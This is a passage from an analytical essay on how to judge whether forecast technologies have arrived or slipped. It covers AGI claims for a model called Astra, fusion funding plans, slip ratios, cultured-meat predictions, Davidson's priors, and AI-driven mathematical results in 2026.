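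On this view AGI has passed first sale and reached widespread use, the top rung of the ladder, because companies sell these models and people use them every day. People who disagree about whether fusion has arrived agree about what researchers have built, but not about which rung counts. The dispute about AGI is instead over whether the models already in use are AGI.

### The case that it is not

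Much of the disagreement is about whom the machine has to match. Chen and his colleagues compare a model with one person, who can do a few things well and many things passably. OpenAI's charter compares it with everyone who does valuable work, including accountants at accounting and surgeons at surgery. A model could match any one person's breadth and still do worse than most specialists at their own jobs. A reply on a philosophy blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This objection matters for coding forecasts, because a coder can grant that language models have general intelligence and still record a forecast about AGI as unfulfilled.

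Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but an eight-year-old also fails at most of what Astra can do, and nobody concludes that the child lacks general intelligence. Such failures are strong evidence that Astra cannot do "virtually any cognitive task", but very weak evidence that it falls short of the standard that Chen and his colleagues use.

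Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, objects to how current systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and would not need the whole internet. A theory of intelligence could reasonably require this, but a definition based on what a system can do excludes it. Ben Goertzel, another of these early researchers, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

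Brockman's main evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

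A coder has to decide whether this memory is part of the thing being judged. Barney Clark's artificial heart worked only while connected to a compressor, and a coder who counts the heart with its compressor should count the model with its memory. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with them. But neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. The test's makers say they are not claiming that it is, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, called the result impressive but no proof in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and METR's later findings also suggest this.

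### The AI effect

Supporters of the AGI claim often reply that critics will never be satisfied, because people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. They call this the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Musser observes that the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after chess, Go and chatbots, but that the AI companies now habitually try to erase it.

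The AI effect would keep AGI on lists of deferred technologies, because people would always redefine "AGI" as whatever machines could not yet do. Sceptics could then report decade after decade that AGI had not arrived, even as machines met every goal that earlier sceptics had set.

Some revisions are sensible, though. Many people once expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be able to do much else, but Deep Blue could only play chess. This was evidence that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so it made sense to stop using it as one. A coder should still record the goal of beating the champion as met.

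The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the AI's result is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The timing invites suspicion, since their definition is new and would take away one of AI's greatest successes, but the worry behind it is older. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, philosophers argued over whether a proof that no human could check by hand was really a proof. De Toffoli and Duede have a good case that understanding is a separate goal that AI has not yet met. But the goal mathematicians set in advance was to prove the hypothesis, and a coder should record that as met in November 2026.

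Readers can tell a dodge from a correction by checking when the critic named the test. According to AGI Society, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten tasks well before Astra existed and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the same list when he answered Huang. It would be harder to hold Walsh to his promise to eat his hat, because he didn't say which trivial things he had in mind.

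## What counts as a promised date, and when has it slipped?

A coder uses an arrival threshold to decide when a goal was met, but needs a promised date to call it late, and old goals usually have many. Three of the statements that Takeda and colleagues collected come from 2016, and they put fusion 10, 20 and 25 years away. The first gives 2026, and no fusion plant supplies a grid, so anyone who quotes only that statement can add another missed date to fusion's record. The other two give 2036 and 2041, which are still in the future.

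### Whose date, and what kind of date?

A date can come from the people running a project, from an outside expert or from the press. Project leaders know the schedule best, but they also need money, and an early date helps them raise it. According to Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), many of the dates now given for demonstration plants, in the 2030s and early 2040s, are programme or developer targets rather than independently validated schedules.

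Second-hand dates are harder to code. Takeda and colleagues made two entries from a single article, Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005). In one, they quote the remark that "some believe" commercial fusion is another fifty years away, and record a wait of 50 years. In the other, they seem to have added those fifty years to a 2025 target for a demonstration plant, and record 70. Neither figure is clearly Dean's own estimate.

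The coder also has to ask what the speaker meant by the date. Suppose some forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so things they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. If they name the year by which a goal has an even chance of being met, they will miss half their dates. If they name the earliest plausible year, say one with a 10% chance, they will miss nine out of ten. A coder who records these early dates as promises will find that 90% of technologies are late, although the forecasters made no mistake.

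Eight of the fusion statements give only a minimum wait, such as "at least 25 years away". Takeda and colleagues recorded the minimum as the forecast, even though fusion arriving later than that wouldn't refute the statement. They also recorded a maximum, "no later than the 2050s", as a wait of 28 years.

### A plan with five dates

The best-known conditional promise in fusion is in *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the US fusion programme at the time. ERDA's planners did not know how much money they would get, so they described five funding paths, called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a working demonstration reactor.

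| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | "Aggressive": ample but limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | "Accelerated": money a secondary concern | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

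Paths II to IV cost about the same in total, because a slower programme pays its staff for longer, but their annual costs differ much more.

The date also depended on a review of the physics and engineering that ERDA planned for 1979, which could change it even if funding stayed on path III. The planners listed an optimistic case that ended in 1995 and a pessimistic one that ended in 2005. Elsewhere they described 1998 as the "earliest possible" date on this path, which seems to conflict with the optimistic case. They also warned that accepting more technical risk could make any of the dates earlier.

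Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists the funding Congress provided. Between 1978 and 1998 it totalled about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, using Rowberg's price adjustment, or 29% of the cost of path III. Funding was slightly above path II in 1978 and 1979, fell below it in 1980 and stayed below it. In 1995, when path III called for just over $1 billion, Congress provided the equivalent of about $170 million. The programme's 2025 budget was $790 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. After inflation, that is a little over half of what it received in 1978.

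Congress also passed a law in 1980 that set the year 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but it never appropriated the money the law authorised. Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, writes that the law's provisions were never implemented.

### Did the researchers break their promise?

Bob Davis, a science writer for the Wall Street Journal, wrote that fusion researchers "promised endless energy by the year 2000" and delivered only laughs. His line, which appears in a passage from the book *The Myths Of August* reposted online in 2021, does not mention funding. Even a two-sentence item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported both that fusion research needed another 30 years and that this timetable required a larger budget, or a somewhat larger one combined with more help from abroad.

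The researchers argue that every date depended on funding that Congress didn't provide. This is a good defence against the charge of breaking a promise, since a promise whose condition fails is neither kept nor broken. But it doesn't show that they would have met the dates if they had received the money.

There is some evidence that it would not have been. Congress did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, an early step in the plan, but Rowberg recounts that the experiments meant to show that fusion was scientifically feasible were repeatedly postponed. By 2000 the best machines of this type had produced about 0.6 times the power used to heat their fuel, and a power station would need to produce more than ten times that heating power. Funding also depended on progress. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another 40 to 50 years was probably a major reason Congress steered the programme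 towards basic science.

Politicians complained of delay even before the plan's dates had arrived. In 1974 officials expected a demonstration reactor in the late 1990s. Two years later they told Congress that it could not be ready before 2005 to 2010, a delay of about ten years, because the administration had chosen a slower, cheaper pace. A congressional committee called "this slippage" unacceptable and added money.

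Whether the plan's 1998 date counts as a miss depends on the question. It does if the question is whether goals are met by the dates people give, because anyone who used 1998 as a forecast in 1976 was also relying on Congress to meet the plan's condition. A study of how well engineers estimate when they get what they ask for should exclude the plan, because these engineers didn't get it. Quoting 1998 without its condition and then blaming the engineers confuses the two questions.

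### Measuring how fast a date moves

A missed date shows that a goal is late, but not whether it is getting any closer. The *slip ratio* measures this by comparing two promises:

slip ratio = (new promised date − old promised date) / (years between the two promises)

Suppose that in 1970 people promise a goal for 2000, and in 1990 they promise it for 2010. The date has moved by 10 years while 20 years have passed, so the ratio is 0.5. The possible values mean the following:

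- Below 0, people have brought the date forward.
- At 0, the date has not moved.
- Between 0 and 1, the goal is late but approaching.
- At 1, it stays equally far away, as in the joke about fusion.
- Above 1, it is receding.

If a ratio below 1 stays constant, the remaining wait is the latest promised wait divided by (1 − ratio). In the example, the wait promised in 1990 was 20 years, and 20/(1 − 0.5) is 40 years, so the goal arrives in 2030. The promised dates converge on that year. In 2010 people promise 2020, in 2020 they promise 2025, and so on.

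For the US fusion programme, the ratio depends on which 1976 date the coder uses. In 1990 the government adopted a new target of 2025. Measured from path V, the date had slipped by 35 years in 14, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio is 1.9 from path III and 1.4 from path II. Fusion was receding by all three measures, so the sceptic is right about this period, although using the earliest date exaggerates how fast.

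The two promises must also refer to the same milestone. Rowberg describes 2025 as the target for commercial fusion, but the American Institute of Physics reported in 1995 that the goal was a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040. A coder who compared the demonstration date of 1998 with the commercial date of 2040 would get a ratio of 3. The new target was also conditional, since a presidential panel thought it reasonable if the necessary funds were available. The government's plan called for $366 million in 1996, but Congress provided $244 million. By 2000 the programme had no target date for commercial fusion, so no further slip could be measured.

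Extrapolating from a slip ratio is risky. Takeda and colleagues summarise their curve as waits of 19.3, 28.3, 27.8 and 17.8 years at ten-year intervals ending in 2023. These waits put fusion in 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the slip ratio was 1.9 in the first decade, 0.95 in the second and 0 in the third, or 0.95 over all three. Fusion would arrive in 2041 if the last decade's ratio continued, and in 2379 if the thirty-year ratio did. The data are too weak to put much trust in either date.

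The ratio has a selection problem too. People make a second promise only if the goal is still open, so a goal met on its first date never gets a ratio. One remedy is to count the actual arrival date as the last promise. Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 then has a ratio of 0.75, because the date moved 30 years, to 1997, over the 40 years after the forecast. Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing has a ratio just below zero, because the landing came shortly before his deadline.

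### Goals that the Japanese surveys repeated

The Japanese expert surveys are useful for finding slippage because they asked about some goals repeatedly. Yokoo gives the predicted years for several of these goals. In the following cases, the wording stayed the same from one survey to the next, so the two dates refer to the same goal.

| Topic | Surveys | Predicted years | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
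| National emergency medical network | 1971 and 1977 | 1986, then 1990 | 0.7 |
| Traffic control in large cities | 1971 and 1977 | 1983, then 1996 | 2.2 |
| Measures against the spread of cancer | 1982 and 1987 | 1999, then 2002 (or 2003, then 2005) | 0.6 (or 0.4) |
| Optimum control of city traffic | 1987 and 1992 | 1998, then 2003 | 1.0 |
| Large amorphous solar cells | 1987 and 1992 | 1998, then 2004 | 1.2 |

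The ratios range from 0.4 to 2.2. Much of this spread could be noise, because the surveys were only five or six years apart and moving a date by one year changes the ratio by about 0.2. Yokoo also picked these topics as illustrations, and most of them were goals that nobody had met.

The wording of the emergency network topic did change. In 1982 it became a nationwide system in which a central medical centre would diagnose all the data, and the predicted year moved to 1997. By 1992 it was the exchange of images and other information between ambulances and hospitals, expected by 2003. A coder who treats these as one goal sees the date slip from 1986 to 2003, a ratio of 0.8. Yet Yokoo reports that Japan has largely achieved what the early surveys described. The ninth survey included another version, predicted for 2021, and Yokoo expects such topics to return whenever the existing system stops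 being good enough.

Preventing metastasis (the spread of cancer) is a much better example of real slippage, because the wording hardly changed as the date moved back. But the coder still has to choose which dates to compare, because each survey listed the goal twice. The 1982 survey gave 1999 and 2003, and the 1992 survey gave 2007 and 2011. Comparing the earlier date from each survey gives a ratio of 0.8 (eight years of slippage in ten years), and so does comparing the later ones. A coder who mixes them can get 0.4 (from 2003 to 2007) and report that the goal was approaching quickly, or get 1.2 (from 1999 to 2011) and report that it was receding.

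The choice of survey topics may also push such ratios towards 1. Yokoo notes that the forecasts normally fall 15 to 20 years ahead, and the dates for metastasis were between 15 and 21 years ahead in all four surveys. If the organisers tend to keep topics that still seem about that far off, the topics that return will seem never to get closer.

Cloning shows why extrapolating from these ratios can mislead. If we treat the 1971 forecast for laboratory animals (2000) and the 1997 forecast for livestock (2015) as dates for one goal, the date slipped 15 years in 26, a ratio of 0.58. At that rate, cloning would arrive in 2039. But Dolly the sheep had already been born when the 1997 survey appeared, and researchers reported the first mice cloned from adult body cells in 1998, two years before the date forecast in 1971.

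### The cultured-meat predictions

The largest collection of promises for a single technology described here concerns meat grown from animal cells. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 273 predictions, 186 of them compiled by journalists at the magazine Mother Jones. By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market had come due. Ten were correct, and the other 80 were too optimistic.

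Recoding would change some entries, but the record would still be terrible. Three of the first nine successes gave only a minimum wait, such as a company's remark that its product was "at least two years" away. Another was the company Eat Just's promise in December 2020 to sell a chicken nugget that same week. The failures include a 2006 statement by the scientist Paul Kosnik that a processed meat product was attainable within five years "if funding is available". A commenter points out that New Harvest, a charity founded in 2004 to promote the field, said it had raised only about $7.5 million in total. Kosnik's condition may well not have been met, just as ERDA's was not.

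Eat Just, then called JUST, also shows how little a slip ratio can reveal about the next few years. In February 2018 the company promised its first cultured meat by the end of that year, and in February 2019 it promised it by the end of 2019. The ratio is exactly 1, which would mean that the product never arrives. But it went on sale in December 2020, at a loss, at one restaurant in Singapore.

The main objection to the dataset is about who made the predictions. Most came from companies, and one commenter observes that companies need to attract investors, staff and publicity, so we should expect their dates to be optimistic. Another warns against drawing conclusions about cultured meat in particular until someone compares its record with those of other fields. The researcher Anders Sandberg suspects that people who think a technology is impossible or very distant tend not to give a date,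 so they would be missing from any collection of dated predictions, even one that included no companies.

Ignoring a condition can make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities asked a small panel about the future of cultured meat. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, two later evaluators concluded that the panel had probably been too pessimistic. The causes they identified included a units error and the use of conditional cost studies as predictions.

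### How the boldest date makes a goal recede

Optimistic predictions also come due first. When someone scored the cultured-meat dataset in January 2022, most of the 273 predictions were still open, and many of those gave later dates. An early score therefore reflects the optimists' accuracy more than the whole group's.

An invented example shows that this can create slippage where there was none. In 1990, five experts predict that a goal will be met in 2000, 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040 respectively, and none of them ever changes their mind. The median stays at 2020, so its slip ratio is 0. The goal is met in 2020.

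Now suppose a journalist writes about the goal every ten years and always quotes the most exciting date that has not yet passed. The 1990 article gives 2000 as the date, the 2000 article gives 2010, and the 2010 article gives 2020. Anyone who reads the articles in order will conclude that the goal is always ten years away. The slip ratio is 1, although no expert has moved a date. Someone who scores the predictions at the end of 2010 will find that the two that have come due were both wrong.

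A compiler can avoid this by recording every dated statement from a fixed set of sources and using the median for each year. If that is too much work, the compiler can follow one source that repeats the same question, such as the Japanese surveys. In either case, the compiler has to choose the rule before looking at the dates and keep statements such as "not in my lifetime" or "never", even though they give no year to put in the table.

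## Do lists of successes and of mathematical conjectures avoid the problem?

Someone who wants AGI to look close can also pick cases, by listing hard goals that people met. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates when AGI might arrive without judging how close AI already was, mainly from how long comparable efforts had taken. It gives most weight to a comparison with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. It lists 11 such achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years.

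### Eleven achievements

A shorter account of the same work, by Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives dates for four examples.

| Example | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1930: nobody knew of the strong nuclear force | 1951: first nuclear power plant | 21 |
| Genetics | 1927: nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information | 1957: biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
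| Antibiotics | 1900: treatments for infection were primitive | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotic were on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no controlled, sustained flight in a heavier-than-air machine | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |

All four took less time than the median for the 11. The starting dates also mark times when people lacked the relevant knowledge, whereas AGI is counted from 1956, when researchers adopted it as a goal. Hardly anyone was trying to build a nuclear power station in 1930. People had been trying to fly long before 1900, and the British engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, which was 104 years after Cayley's sketch but three years after Davidson's starting date.

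Davidson concedes that "there is clearly a selection bias in this list", and lowered one of his estimates to allow for it. If the 11 achievements were typical, people would meet half of all such goals within 75 years. His conservative estimate is that a goal of this kind has only a 25% chance of being met in its first 100 years.

This discount is easier to judge as a number of missing goals. The median is 75 years, so at least six of the 11 achievements, and possibly all of them, took less than a century. Six successes would be 25% of 24 goals, and 11 would be 25% of 44. The conservative estimate therefore amounts to assuming that the list omits between 13 and 33 comparable goals that nobody met within a century, or more if it also omits successes. This assumption seems plausible, but it is a guess about how many failures people have forgotten. Davidson warns readers not to take his exact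 numbers seriously and thinks someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

His optimistic estimate is harder to defend. It gives a goal an even chance of being achieved within 50 years. But the median time for the 11 achievements was 75 years, so at most five of them (45%) can have taken 50 years or less. The estimate therefore gives an unmet goal better odds than the hand-picked successes had. The list doesn't support that much optimism about AGI, though there may be other reasons for it.

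He also checked his estimates against the present. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, and put the expected number to arrive in the next ten years at less than 0.5. If all ten had just begun and were as quick as the 11 achievements, about one would arrive in that time. This is a sensible test, because it starts from goals whose outcomes nobody yet knows. But he puts little weight on it, since the number of technologies and the number expected to arrive are both rough judgements.

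The academics who reviewed the work suggested other classes, including what Davidson summarises as "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". The examples are immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last, so the list gives a success rate of one in six. This list is no fairer than the other, since an ambition has to go unachieved for a very long time to count as ancient.

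Davidson himself proposes two better lists. One would contain predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy at the time. The other would contain what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, and he would use it to test his whole method. Both would work like the Japanese surveys if the compiler took every prediction from a fixed set of sources. A compiler who relied on famous predictions would mostly find ones that came true, along with a few that people remember because they were laughably wrong.

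### Wright, Fermi and everyone else who tried to fly

Optimists about AGI also tell stories about inventors who thought they would fail. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what that meant, and that Fermi answered ten per cent. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first such reaction in December 1942.

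Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Wright's forecast was clearly wrong, but he gave it after a discouraging season of glider tests, and people repeat it because he flew two years later. They don't repeat the forecast of an inventor who said "fifty years" about some other machine in 1901 and was right.

One objection is that nobody in 1901 could have known to ask the Wrights, so a fair class would include everyone who tried to fly. Enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flight in 1863, forty years before the first powered airplane flight. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, died after a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley had money from the US War Department, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Some of these people were far too optimistic, so a collection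 of everyone's forecasts would show errors in both directions.

This wider class is the right one for judging how well inventors predict their own success, but it is less useful for judging whether a goal will be met. Nearly every team that tried to fly failed, yet flight arrived because one success was enough. AGI is the same kind of goal, so the failure of most laboratories would not prevent it. To learn how often such goals are met, a compiler would need to list the other things inventors were attempting in 1863, including those that nobody ever achieved.

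### Conjectures from Wikipedia

Mathematics is a better place to look for a complete record. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. The date it was posed is usually known, and mathematicians mostly agree on whether it has been settled. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020, and Bergal describes it for AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

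Unlike the sceptic's list of unmet goals or Davidson's list of achievements, this one contains both solved and unsolved cases, so it could have produced a high rate or a low one. The researchers used the *Kaplan-Meier method* to account for conjectures that were still open. This is the calculation applied earlier to ten goals, with the abandoned ones counted as censored cases. Suppose mathematicians have solved three of only five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years.

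1. At 10 years, one of the five falls, so 4/5 (80%) remain unsolved.
2. At 20 years, the younger open conjecture leaves the calculation as a censored case. The 80% doesn't change.
3. At 40 years, one of the remaining three falls. The share unsolved is now 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
4. At 60 years, the older open conjecture leaves in the same way.
5. At 100 years, the only one left falls, and the share unsolved drops to zero.

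The final estimate is zero because the longest wait in the record ended in a solution, even though two of the five are still open. That estimate depends on a single case. The real curve also ends at zero, after 750 years. The researchers left this point out when they fitted a smooth curve because their spreadsheet could not take the logarithm of zero.

The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures would still be open after that time and a quarter after 234 years. It implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, however old it is.

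Bergal names three ways in which people's memory could distort these figures. They do not all push in the same direction:

- People may remember an old conjecture more easily if someone solved it. The record then lacks old failures, which makes the half-life too short.
- People may also remember very recent solutions more easily. This matters only if the number of new conjectures has changed over time. If mathematicians now pose more than they used to, recent solutions include many young conjectures, and the half-life again comes out too short.
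- Especially hard conjectures may become better known. The record then has too many slow cases, as a list of famously late technologies does, and the half-life is too long.

Nobody has measured these effects, so it is unclear whether the true half-life is longer or shorter than 117 years. The later part of the curve also depends on few conjectures. The best evidence would come from the conjectures that were still open in 2014, because the researchers listed them before anyone knew what would happen to them. At 0.6% a year, though, only three or four in every hundred should have been resolved by 2020, so a test would need a long list.

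One remedy for faulty memory is to take every problem from a single source. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems that Paul Erdős posed, many of them obscure. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). But mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and the status changed only when someone rediscovered or checked the solution. Using the date of the change would therefore overstate how long those problems took to solve. Bloom also had to decide what Erdős meant when the wording was unclear. He hoped that the easier problems would be solved with modern methods, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Anyone who studied only that core would wrongly conclude that Erdős's problems are almost never solved.

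Mathematical conjectures don't strongly support either the optimist or the pessimist. At a rate of 0.6% a year, an open conjecture has an 11% chance of being resolved in the next 20 years. Davidson used this rate for one of his four comparisons. He thought this comparison had the best data of the four but was the least informative, because he doubted that developing AGI is much like resolving a conjecture.

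### What happened in 2026

Five years after Davidson's report, AI systems began to solve open problems in large numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2 December 2026), djbinder tried to measure the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy help from AI. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

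Ranking by mentions solves part of the selection problem. The compiler no longer decides which problems are important, and anyone with the same papers could repeat the count. A problem also stays in the ranking after someone solves it, so successes don't disappear from it the way chess disappeared from lists of things computers could not do.

Fame still affects the result. Problems that stay open for a long time collect mentions, while those settled within a year or two rarely get much discussion. Large fields also produce more papers than small ones. A famous solution sets off a burst of new papers, so a fair count has to stop before the solutions appear, or it will move solved problems up the ranking.

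The choice of period could also bias the count, since people count things when something dramatic has just happened. There is little reason to suspect that here, because no year between 1992 and 2025 had more than four resolutions. AI also did more than search for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones.

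The online catalogue ProofAtlas made its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by having language models compare problems in pairs and judge which was more important. The criteria include scholarly and historical fame, so memory affects this ranking too. But each edition is fixed, and problems keep their ranks after someone resolves them, so researchers can follow all 500 from a known date.

### How many problems did the AI try?

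A list of solved problems has the same defect as a list of achievements unless it includes the number attempted. In August 2026, after OpenAI had announced ten results, someone replying in the newsletter Understanding AI complained that there was little evidence about the failures and guessed that the company had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The clearest count of problems attempted at that time came from a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians helped sort these problems into tiers of significance. AI had solved three, mostly less interesting ones.

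OpenAI's model attempted many more problems for the company's next release. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written for the research group Paradigm 3, reports that the model had tried about 4,000. That is a success rate of 9.3%, compared with the 45% OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement.

The rate depends on the threshold for success, as it does for technologies. The 372 include special cases as well as full solutions. Counting only the full solutions, which are 63% of them, or about 234, lowers the rate to 5.9%. Counting only the 156 or so that came with a complete machine-checked proof lowers it to 3.9%. The rate also depends on which problems are sampled, since it would be 100% among those in the published papers and zero among the other 3,628.

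These figures also bear on the idea that famous problems are harder. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the ProofAtlas top 500 among the 372. The model therefore got a result on at least 18% of the top 500, even if it tried them all. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 less prominent problems, a rate of at most about 8%. So the model got results at least twice as often on the more prominent problems. This shows that fame is a poor measure of how difficult a problem will be for AI, though not that the famous problems were easier. OpenAI may have put more effort into them, and at least one of its most famous results did not come from the standard procedure.

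That result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on the centre line of a strip. The October paper excluded zeros from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. A coder who recorded only "open" or "solved" would still have marked the hypothesis as open in October, before the full proof followed on 20 November.

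### Why the constant hazard failed

At a hazard of 0.6% a year, 100 open conjectures should yield about 0.3 solutions in six months. In the last six months, 32 of the 100 most discussed problems were solved, about a hundred times as many. The two lists differ, so comparing the second with its own past is fairer. At most 31 of its problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, less than one a year, so the rate in the last six months was at least 70 times higher.

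The old curve gave no warning because it plots solutions against the *age* of a conjecture, not the calendar year. It can show whether conjectures become harder or easier to solve as they get older, but each point combines conjectures from different centuries, so the curve hides any change in how mathematicians work. Treating the hazard as constant in age may have been reasonable, but applying it to future years also required assuming that the means of solving problems would stay roughly the same.

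Before 2026, a conjecture was usually settled because a mathematician with the right skills chose to spend months or years on it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced most of its October results by giving one prompt to one AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Thousands of neglected problems could suddenly be worked on.

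Adding the new data to the old average would not fix the forecast, because the combined rate would describe neither period. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 problems were open throughout. The years from 1992 to 2025 contribute 3,400 problem-years and at most 31 solutions, and the last six months add 50 problem-years and 32 solutions. Together they give a hazard of at most 1.8% a year, which is about twice the old rate but far below the recent one.

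Davidson acknowledged that a constant chance of success was unrealistic. He argued that the inputs he chose mattered more than the shape of the model, and he found that models in which AGI requires several steps gave similar answers after a few decades. Those models don't account for the arrival of a new way to do the steps. He also tried measuring effort in researchers or computing power instead of years, which allows progress to speed up when effort does. This roughly doubled or tripled the chance of AGI by 2036, a small change compared with what happened in mathematics.

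Extrapolating the new rate would repeat the mistake. If 32% of the remaining 68 problems were solved in the next six months, that would be about 22 more. The true number could be higher, because the models are improving, or lower, because the remaining problems may be the hardest for AI. The means of achieving a goal can also disappear. A crewed Mars landing became less likely in any given year after Congress declined to fund the 1969 plan, even though rocket engineers had lost none of their knowledge.

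How far the change in mathematics applies to AGI depends on what AGI still lacks. Davidson included conjectures because AGI might need a deep insight, such as an algorithmic breakthrough. If that is what is missing, the old rate is far too low, because machines can produce such insights in hours. If AGI instead lacks the kind of judgement METR found missing when it asked models to design evaluations, their success with theorems is much weaker evidence, because nobody can check judgement the way a computer checks a proof.

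## Have the dates given for AGI kept receding?

A change as sudden as the one in mathematics should also show up in the dates people give for AGI. For decades, AGI has met the minimum condition for inclusion in a list of deferred technologies, since Good's guess of 1978 for an AI-driven explosion in science passed and researchers carried on. The joke about fusion is a stronger claim, because it implies that the predicted date moves about one year later for every year that passes, a slip ratio of about 1.

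Good's own date receded faster than the one in the joke. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. He thought such a machine would set off the explosion, so his date for the explosion had receded 16 years in eight, a ratio of 2.

Other famous early dates are less reliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests many were more cautious. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32% within 20 to 50, but 42% expected it to take more than 50. Those 42% were predicting a date after 2022, so the missed dates of the period don't count against them.

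Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had failed so visibly. He knows of no other expert survey until 2005. Anyone who claims that experts have been promising AGI for seventy years is ignoring most of three decades when few of them did.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known test of the idea that AGI is always about twenty years away. It used 257 statements about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

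Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If they gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used it unchanged. These rules can produce odd results. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that AI would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule would turn into a forecast for 2229.

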